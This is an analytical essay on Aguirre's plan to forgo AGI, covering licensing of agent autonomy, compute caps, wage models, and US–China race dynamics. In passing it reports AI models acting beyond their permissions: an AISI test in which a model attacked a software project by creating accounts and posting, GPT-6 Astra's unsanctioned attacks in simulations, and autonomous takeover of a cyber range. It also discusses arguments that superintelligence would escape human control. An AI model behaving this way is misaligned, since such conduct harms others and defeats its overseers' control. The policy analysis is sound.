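
The table applies the Future of Life Institute's tests for the three AGI properties to Claude Fable 5.2 when a company uses it as an agent.

| Property | FLI's test | Claude Fable 5.2 as an agent | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Leading agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Yes |
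| Generality | Has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones | It can do far more than GPT-4, which FLI already counts as strongly general | Yes |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at its best tasks and, if it is a general model, across a broad range | It is much more capable than o3, which FLI already counts as strongly intelligent | Yes |

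The agent scores three, which puts it in RT-3, FLI's tier for AGI. Its failures on the Remote Labor Index show that it still falls short of what Aguirre calls full AGI. FLI's tests are easier to pass than that standard because they allow for weaknesses.

The tests also show which combinations are most likely to create AGI. GPT-3 was general, AlphaFold is intelligent and a trading bot is autonomous, so each belongs in RT-1. Connecting them would put all three properties in one system, but it would still lack expertise in law or engineering and so could not perform at expert level across a broad range of tasks. By contrast, o3 was already general and intelligent, so software that let it carry out long tasks without supervision could have moved it from RT-2 to RT-3 with no change to the model itself.

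The danger therefore comes much less from connecting narrow tools than from letting a strong general model act freely. Aguirre's broader test of autonomy partly accounts for this, but under that test the best general models may be too close to AGI to use as components in his composite systems.

### Rules for systems, speed and autonomy

Regulators could start by testing whole systems as well as the models inside them. FLI's tiers already apply to systems, but a system's builder is not always easy to identify. A small company might rent a model from one firm and a search service from another, then write only the program that connects them. The rules would have to make that company responsible for the combined system, even if it has never trained a model. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety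 of the whole system.

Regulators could not test every possible system. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups, and a new program for assigning tasks could change how any group behaves. Regulators would also have to monitor systems in use, perhaps by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest.

Another option is to lower the speed cap. The next table shows how many agents could run at once under different caps and how long they would take to repeat the DNA search. It assumes that each agent runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and that any number of agents could share the work efficiently.

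| Speed cap, in FLOP/s | Agents running at once | Time for the DNA search | H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (Aguirre's cap) | 10,000 | 2 hours | 101,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 20 hours | 10,100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 8 days | 1,010 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 | 83 days | 101 |

A lower cap would give people more time to notice a problem and stop the agents. But it would not make the agents less capable, and a tenfold improvement in efficiency would cancel a tenfold cut. A cap of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would also affect clusters of only about 100 chips, including many that do harmless work. Slower agents might still be hard to follow. If a person could check ten hours of an agent's work in one hour, checking the whole DNA search would still take about a year.

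The most direct fix is to require permission for autonomy. A license could list what a system may do without asking. The DNA agents, for example, might be free to read databases and run analyses, but need a person's approval to contact anyone, spend money, order DNA or start more agents. Software outside the model would enforce the list, so the agents could not change it. That software could be short enough for engineers to formally verify. In the AISI test, a block on creating accounts and posting messages would have stopped the attack on the software project, whatever caused the model's behavior.

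Limiting the permissions of strong general models would also preserve more of AI's benefits than banning them, but Aguirre would have to take secure restrictions into account when deciding whether a system is a tool.

The hardest part would be keeping the approvals meaningful. If each of 950 agents asked for permission once an hour and each request took a minute to judge, the company would need 16 people working without a break. It could save money by approving whole categories of action in advance, and companies that want AI to replace workers would have a strong incentive to do so. Gwern's market argument applies here too, and a license would help only if regulators held every competitor to the same limits.

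Enforcement would be easiest for models that run on their developer's own computers, because the developer controls the software that grants permission. People who run open-weight models choose that software themselves, and these models are only a few months behind the leading ones. A licensing system that did not cover open-weight models would therefore delay unrestricted agents by only those few months.

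## What forgoing AGI would mean for growth, jobs and wages

Rules that make AI agents wait for a person's approval would also make it harder for companies to replace people with agents. Aguirre would welcome that. He argues that companies want AGI, rather than just better AI, because AGI can replace workers one for one. Wages make up a large part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, so even a fraction of that money would bring AI companies trillions of dollars in annual revenue. He adds that few people would pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer would pay that much to replace a worker.

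Some companies openly aim to automate all work. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* reports that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu estimated the startup's potential market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what people worldwide earn in wages.

Aguirre thinks tools can provide most of the economic gains without this replacement. In a footnote, Keep The Future Human explains that wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much. Stopping short of AGI would therefore give people "the productivity without the vanished human wages". The footnote relies on work by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues.

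### How wages can rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In its model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a computation threshold that rises over time. The tasks also depend on one another, much as a restaurant with ten times as many ovens still needs waiters. As machines take over some tasks, the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck, and employers pay more for it.

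Let *K* be the amount of machinery and *Φ* the share of tasks that machines can do. With one unit of labor, overall productivity set to 1, and a moderate degree of dependence between tasks (an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.5), their formulas for output *Y* and the wage *w* become:

*Y* = 1 / [*Φ*²/*K* + (1 − *Φ*)²]

*w* = *Y*² × (1 − *Φ*)²

These formulas apply as long as human work is scarcer than machine work. The table shows the results for an economy with nine units of machinery.

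| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 75% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

The wage peaks at about 4.3, when machines can do 68% of the tasks, and falls by more than three quarters by the time they can do 90%. People are still needed for the remaining tenth, but so many have crowded into those tasks that their work is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only as much as a machine with the same output.

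The example assumes that nobody builds more machines. If machines could do 90% of tasks and the amount of machinery quadrupled to 36 units, human work would become scarce again and the wage would rise from 1 to about 9.5. If machines could do everything, the wage would stay at 1 however many machines there were. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment.

They simulate four versions of the race. In the slowest, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output both keep rising. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years or within five. Wages collapse before then, and output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but some always remain for people. Wages still collapse, and they start to recover only around the ninth year. Wages may therefore fall even if full automation never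 arrives, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes.

This is a problem for Aguirre's argument, because a ban on AGI would leave some work for people but would not by itself prevent a wage collapse. His footnote is also too optimistic about productivity. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had. This government would not stop automation, because with Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, nine times the pace in the slowest simulation.

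The model's results also depend on other assumptions, so it is more useful for showing what affects wages than for predicting them. If land or minerals limit growth, wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. If AI also automates research, workers may become so much more productive that wages rise again after the collapse.

### Helping workers or replacing them

Whether AI assists people or replaces them also affects how much power they have. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that workers can insist on a share of the gains when AI lets them do new things, because employers still need them, but lose that bargaining power when AI copies what they already do. A government could tax the owners of AI and give everyone an income, but the recipients would have little power to stop a later government from taking it away. Brynjolfsson calls this situation the Turing Trap, after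 Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a human.

He also thinks replacement creates less value. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but lived nowhere near as well as people do now. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which also brought new kinds of work.

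In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that only technology that creates new expert tasks is certain to benefit workers. They imagine three AI systems for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 a year in the United States. The first gives untrained people exact instructions, so airlines no longer have to pay for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it may also let beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job that hardly anyone does yet.

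A Chinese delivery platform, for example, gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that handled phone calls with customers. Their customer reviews had been worse than those of other couriers, and the chatbot closed the gap.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that companies invest too little in such tools. One reason is that replacing workers who earn unusually high wages can increase profits even if it makes the company less productive. The Hamilton Project, which published the paper, reports that Acemoglu said of task-creating AI, "this is not the direction that AI is going."

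Critics doubt that anyone can distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. The economist Joshua Gans says in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he does not know what the term means and is not sure anyone does. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction vague and "empirically undertested". It also asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automating factory work. The vagueness would matter a great deal in a law, because the same tool can help one worker and put another out of a job.

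The research on new tasks does support Aguirre on one important point. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. These new specialties gave people other jobs to move to when machines took over the old work. AGI, as Aguirre defines it, could learn the new jobs too. Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of old tasks, so in their model full automation leaves no work that only people can do. Narrow automation can hurt many people badly, but it does not take over every kind of work at once.

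### Whether companies would stop at assistance

Aguirre expects good tools for scientists to provide much of what people hope to get from AGI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives a reason to doubt that such tools would be enough for the economy. They estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of US labor productivity growth since 1988, while about half came from investment in more and better equipment. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so they expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work.

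Erdil and Barnett think AGI could make the economy grow perhaps ten times as fast as it does today, or more. Over ten years, a $100 trillion world economy would reach $122 trillion at 2% annual growth and $619 trillion at 20%. If they are right, a plan that gives scientists excellent tools but leaves most other jobs to people would give up most of the possible growth.

Their forecast has had a mixed record. They expected AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it greatly accelerated research, because research requires practical skills as well as reasoning. For example, they judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks. But AI has already transformed mathematics and sped up AI research, while most ordinary jobs still exist, though laboratory science may fit their forecast better.

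Keep The Future Human cites a more optimistic estimate of what tools can do. A footnote quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4, with further improvements, could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a larger one. If he is right, companies have barely begun to use what they already have, and forgoing AGI would cost the economy much less for the next few decades.

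Erdil and Barnett later founded Mechanize with Besiroglu. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the decision between job-replacing agents and helpful tools "a false choice". They argue that AI that fully replaces workers is so useful that someone will inevitably build it, and that a company can only choose whether to speed this up. The three founders would also profit from such AI. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports Barnett's view that the harm to people who lose their jobs would matter less than making society much richer. Mechanize had no detailed plan for helping those people.

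Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts that technology largely shapes society but objects that Mechanize gives no evidence that a highly automated world would be good.

The claim that AGI is inevitable is strongest when a company acts alone, because agents tend to outcompete tools and a firm that refused to build agents would lose business. The claim is weaker if a law applies to every competitor. Whether governments can enforce such a law, including abroad, is a separate question from whether companies would choose to stop.

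### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. From late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate work rather than to help them do it.

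A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. This would fit the ADP results, since young people are the first to be shut out when companies stop hiring.

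The authors name AI only as a possible cause. Their count of lost jobs starts in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. AI could do few jobs reliably then, so it is unlikely to explain the first losses. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued. The ADP study is better evidence about AI because it compares workers within the same companies, but it covers a period before the most capable agents existed.

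### What has happened to output

Studies of programmers suggest that a large increase in one part of the work can lead to a much smaller increase in the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. But a target like this can encourage developers to split their work into smaller changes, so useful output may have grown less than the number of changes.

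Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If AI had made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% increase in releases would suggest that coding took up only about 36% of the work. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and test the product.

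This resembles the early part of Korinek and Suh's wage curve, where the tasks still left to humans limit output and become more valuable. The resemblance will end if AI learns those tasks too.

Agents are already getting much better at finishing whole projects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance jobs that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports the 41.3% score for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

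Freelancers also find clients and work out what those clients want, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can replace that share of them. But even partial success can weaken Acemoglu and colleagues' argument that automation tools have to be almost flawless, while assistive tools can be useful even if they often fail.

Suppose a company needs 100 projects that freelancers would do for $500 each, or $50,000 in total. It lets an AI attempt all of them at almost no cost, pays $50 to check each result, and sends the 59 failures to freelancers. The company spends $34,500, which is 31% less, and the freelancers lose 41 projects. So an AI that fails more often than it succeeds can still replace people if its mistakes are cheap to find. This would not work for surgery, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

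### Whether a compute cap protects jobs

Aguirre's caps are set at a level meant to prevent superintelligence, and most jobs require far less computation. About 10,000 agents would fit under the speed cap, and if they worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks. A company could also run more clusters under the caps, as long as it kept them separate.

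Compute is also a poor guide to whether a system helps workers or replaces them. Acemoglu and colleagues write that AI that benefits workers is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". They compare the app that Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers with an assistant that helps cleaners with disabilities plan and check their work. They guess that the two differ little technically, but the assistant is meant to give workers more independence and the app is apparently meant to control them. Both systems would be far below any compute cap.

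The definition of Tool AI doesn't make this distinction either. A self-driving taxi is a tool under Aguirre's rules because it can only drive, but it replaces the driver completely. The AI system that directs untrained aircraft mechanics leaves a person doing every repair but still lowers mechanics' pay. Keeping people in control of AI does not guarantee that companies will need many of them. If an assistant let one customer service worker do the work of five, a company with 100 such workers would need only 20, unless customers wanted more help, even if a person approved every answer.

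Aguirre expects many fewer jobs to disappear entirely if nobody builds AGI, but he still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years. He also says that skilled work, such as interpreting the law or giving medical advice, may be at least as easy to automate as less skilled work.

Aguirre's liability and licensing rules would probably protect more jobs than the compute caps. Developers of autonomous general agents would have to pay for any harm the agents caused, so they would charge more for the agents, and employers would have a reason to keep people in positions of responsibility. Aguirre says the jobs easiest to replace are those done at a computer, with little personal contact outside the organization and no legal responsibility to outsiders. Fewer jobs would fit that description if the law required a person to be responsible for more decisions.

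The caps might still help by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the same amount of automation does less damage to wages if there is time to build more machinery first. People would also have more time to retrain. But the caps would slow automation only if they were low enough to limit the systems companies use for ordinary work, and at their present level they mostly are not.

### Basic income, payment for data and public shares

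Because tool AI would also displace workers, Aguirre wants governments to provide a universal basic income or basic assets, such as shares that everyone owns. He also wants society to value and reward work that is hard to automate because people want a human to do it.

Korinek and Suh model a version of this idea. They call jobs that people choose to keep for humans "nostalgic jobs", and give judges and priests as examples. If there are enough nostalgic jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything. But it may become hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges are clearly fairer.

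A basic income of $1,000 a month for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year. To cover that from a 3% dividend, a public fund would have to own about $136 trillion in shares, more than the world economy produces in a year. Taxes could pay for part of it, and very fast growth would make the program much easier to fund. This is a problem for Aguirre's plan, which would give up some of that growth while still leaving many people in need of support.

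Paying people for their data would raise less. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and split a tenth of it equally among the Americans whose writing and other work trained their models, each person would get about $294 a year. Payments based on the value of each contribution would give some people much more, but it would be hard to work out whose text or pictures had improved a model. Data from experts could be worth a lot, though. Acemoglu and colleagues propose intellectual property protections for workers' expertise, which might let aircraft mechanics who train an AI system share in the profits.

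They also suggest changing the incentives that favor automation. Their nine proposals include reforming how investment is taxed, increasing competition between AI companies and giving workers more influence. Governments could start with health care and education, which account for about 18% and 6% of US economic output, because public policy already strongly influences both. A school system could, for example, buy AI that helps teachers adapt lessons to each student and refuse products meant to reduce the number of teachers. Brynjolfsson also wants to correct the incentives instead of slowing technology down. These measures could work with or without a ban on AGI, though they would matter much less if AGI could do every job better and more cheaply.

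Brynjolfsson worries that people who are no longer needed for production would depend on whoever controls the technology. Public shareholding would protect them better than a basic income. A government could cut a basic income in a single budget, but if people owned the shares themselves, it would first have to take away their property. That protection would be weaker if a state fund held the shares for them, as Aguirre suggests, because the government could change who receives the dividends.

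## Whether racing to AGI weakens the countries that race

Governments also want AGI for military reasons. Some defense and intelligence officials think it could be the biggest change in warfare since nuclear weapons, and fear that the first country to build it would gain a lead nobody could overcome. Aguirre thinks this fear is mistaken, because AGI would not stay under the control of the country that built it.

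### Four ways a race can end

Aguirre sees only four possible endings once a race has begun:

1. Someone stops it, by agreement or by force.
2. One side builds powerful AGI and uses it to stop the others.
3. The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.
4. Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He wants an agreement, but expects each side to object that the other would rush ahead.

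The first country to build AGI wins the race only if it can stop every other country from building it too. Aguirre can think of few ways to do that short of war. A cyberattack on a rival's laboratories would probably escalate, and he dismisses as "magical thinking" the idea that an AGI could persuade a rival government to give up. A losing rival would also see that it would soon face either an AGI that nobody controls or one that its enemy controls, so it would have good reason to steal or destroy the system first. Sabotage of a training run or a chip factory could then grow into a major war.

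If nobody attacks and several countries reach superintelligence at about the same time, they will have rushed to build it. Aguirre expects them either to lose control of it or to confront one another with far more dangerous weapons.

The prediction that rivals would attack is the least certain part of this argument. When the United States was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own bomb rather than attacking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree with Aguirre that racing is dangerous but give reasons to doubt that a country would attack to prevent a rival's victory. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, sabotage may not work, and few governments would risk nuclear war over computing that looks harmless. They think an attack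 would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that miscalculation could start a war. AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

### Control Inversion and the suicide race

In "Control Inversion" (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligence would take power from its owners. He says people meaningfully control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down, which he argues they could not do with a superintelligence. He argues that even a loyal one would make most decisions itself, because it would work faster than people and its owners would face competitive pressure, as he had already described in *Keep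 the Future Human*. The newsletter Import AI, whose author works at Anthropic, commented that the essay "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

The argument is about superintelligence, so it doesn't address how much power a country could gain from weaker systems first. Nobody knows at what point more capable AI would start to reduce its owner's power. A government might therefore accept Aguirre's conclusion and still want to get as close to that point as it could.

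Max Tegmark makes a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticizes the "entente" strategy that Amodei had proposed, in which democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would then use military superiority to pressure other countries and a share of AI's benefits to win them over. Tegmark points out that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. His reason is that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

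A reader replied that the crucial disagreement may be over whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than an escaped AI could accept much of Tegmark's argument and still want the democracies to race.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance over countries without it, and China to compete for it. He also thought a large American lead would make development safer, because the United States could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on safety but would have no time to spare if it were only a month or two ahead.

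In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aguirre notes that the commission's report gave surprisingly little justification. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, relied more on private companies and called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and tighter controls on chip exports. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026), says Trump has also resisted calls to slow down because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up.

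A government can decide to race even if it thinks AGI is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which opposes racing, gives an example. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that there is a 20% chance China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as human extinction. They would then see building it as the smaller risk.

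This reasoning depends heavily on what China intends to do. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan in 2025 to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weaker evidence than a government program, but American officials might not wait to find out whether the Chinese government has the same goal.

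### A two-country example

Suppose two equally matched countries can each race or halt. Each scores building AGI first and controlling it at 100, a world where nobody builds AGI at 60, an AGI that its rival builds and controls at 20, and an AGI that nobody controls at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it wins. The table shows one country's average score.

| Chance that the winner keeps control | Both halt | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Chance of the rival halting that makes halting worthwhile |
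|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 54 | 18 | None, racing is always better |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 36 | 12 | 100% |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 29% |
| 10% | 60 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 7% |

When the chance of control is 90%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both race, each scores 54, but each would score 60 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to halt is fragile because each side gains by breaking it.

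When the chance of control is below 60%, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that has halted. It would still race against a rival that raced, so halting makes sense only if it is confident enough that the rival will halt too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. As control becomes less likely, the countries need less trust before halting is worthwhile.

The 60% cutoff comes from the score for a world without AGI. A government that is happy with the present and scores that world at 90 would be willing to halt if the chance of control were below 90%. A government that expects to decline without AGI might score it at 30, and would then race unless the chance of control were below 30%.

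Whether countries race to AGI depends on what each government believes. If American leaders put the chance of controlling AGI at 90% and Chinese leaders put it at 30%, the United States will race. China will then race too, even though it expects the race to end badly. A halt will hold only if both governments doubt that they could control AGI and each is confident enough that the other will stop.

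In this example, neither country should halt alone, because the rival's AGI would be just as likely to escape control. This could change if a country took more care when it had no competitor. If the chance of keeping AGI under control were 10% when both countries raced but 30% when only one did, halting alone would be exactly as good as racing, and above 30% halting would be better.

### How competition affects safety

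Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows the team down. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, measures how bad losing is, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

If two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. If the leader took more care than this, the other team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

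In this model, adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, and so does knowing more about a rival's progress. That second effect complicates agreements that rely on openness, so inspectors would ideally confirm that a country has stopped without revealing how close it had come to AGI.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing are also reasons not to race. Racing for military dominance makes sense only if superintelligence arrives suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. But a rival that understands this has a strong reason to interfere. It may steal the technology, which would erase the leader's advantage, or attack if it can't. It might hold back if it thought it could still win, but a race that close would leave no time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner expected a lead to allow.

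They add that sudden progress would make superintelligence harder to control. Even if it stayed under control, the few officials or executives who commanded it would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory in the race could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if its rival is more than one-ninth likely to do so, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give it enough reason to hold back. But this result depends on racing alone being worse for a country than both holding back. A government confident of keeping control of its AGI might replace the 2 with a 20, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

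Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, reach a more conditional result. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a safe win is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In one version with two equal countries, their formulas imply that each should pause alongside the other if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a country to pause while the other races, that ratio would have to be at least 8.9. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

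If the leading country would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, it has no reason to race if its rival pauses. But in the winner-takes-all version, the country behind will agree to pause only if it considers a catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad as a win is good. American export controls might therefore make the United States more willing to stop and China less willing.

The model offers little support for Aguirre's open-ended caps, because when both countries pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. This is a pause for safety work followed by superintelligence, which is closer to what Bostrom or Amodei would accept.

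### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China. They argue that each country could sabotage the other's attempt at dominance, and that this threat, rather than a treaty, should deter both. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

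A threatened state would first spy on the project and secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the standoff more stable by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate and by building data centers far from cities. Countries would still compete in AI while keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

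MAIM requires much less trust than a treaty, but deterrence works only if both sides know what would trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs clearer limits, and that states must be able to detect violations in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were especially concerned about AI that does AI research without people. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still direct it, and it is hard to say how much more automation would justify an attack.

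Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are skeptical too in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite the article to support their doubt that a country would go to war with a nuclear power over its AI program. Sabotage would also become less effective if better methods let a project run on a few thousand chips in ordinary buildings. And the policy could cause a needless war if one country mistook a commercial training run for a bid for dominance.

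### The power that current AI gives its owners

The UK AI Security Institute published strong evidence of AI's military value on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although the network had no planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

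The test had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A well-defended military network would be harder to break into. Even so, a government with such a model could probably attempt many attacks at once for very little money.

This supports the racers' claim that better AI gives its owner usable power and that a few months' lead can matter. But the lead may not last, because Chinese open-weight models follow closely behind. GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations also suggest that the new models are no easier to control.

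The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who within a country controls this power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

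The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute shows that a state may depend on AI it does not fully control, but here the state is competing for control with a company, not with the AI. The government also showed its power over AI in June by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models. The loss of state power that Aguirre describes is still a prediction about much more capable systems.

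### Talks between the United States and China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20, 2026, that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China about AI incidents that could affect national security. Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

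The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name makes the dialogue sound more like a negotiation over Aguirre's plan than it is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed on the new term. But the Chinese government's statement still says "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions.

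In a November speech, Bessent said the US-China AI channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but made no commitment to slow development. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

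A warning channel could keep one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, which is a realistic concern after the incidents of 2026. Better testing could also make both countries' AI safer while they keep competing. But neither measure would help a government find out whether its rival had stopped, or give it a reason to stop first.

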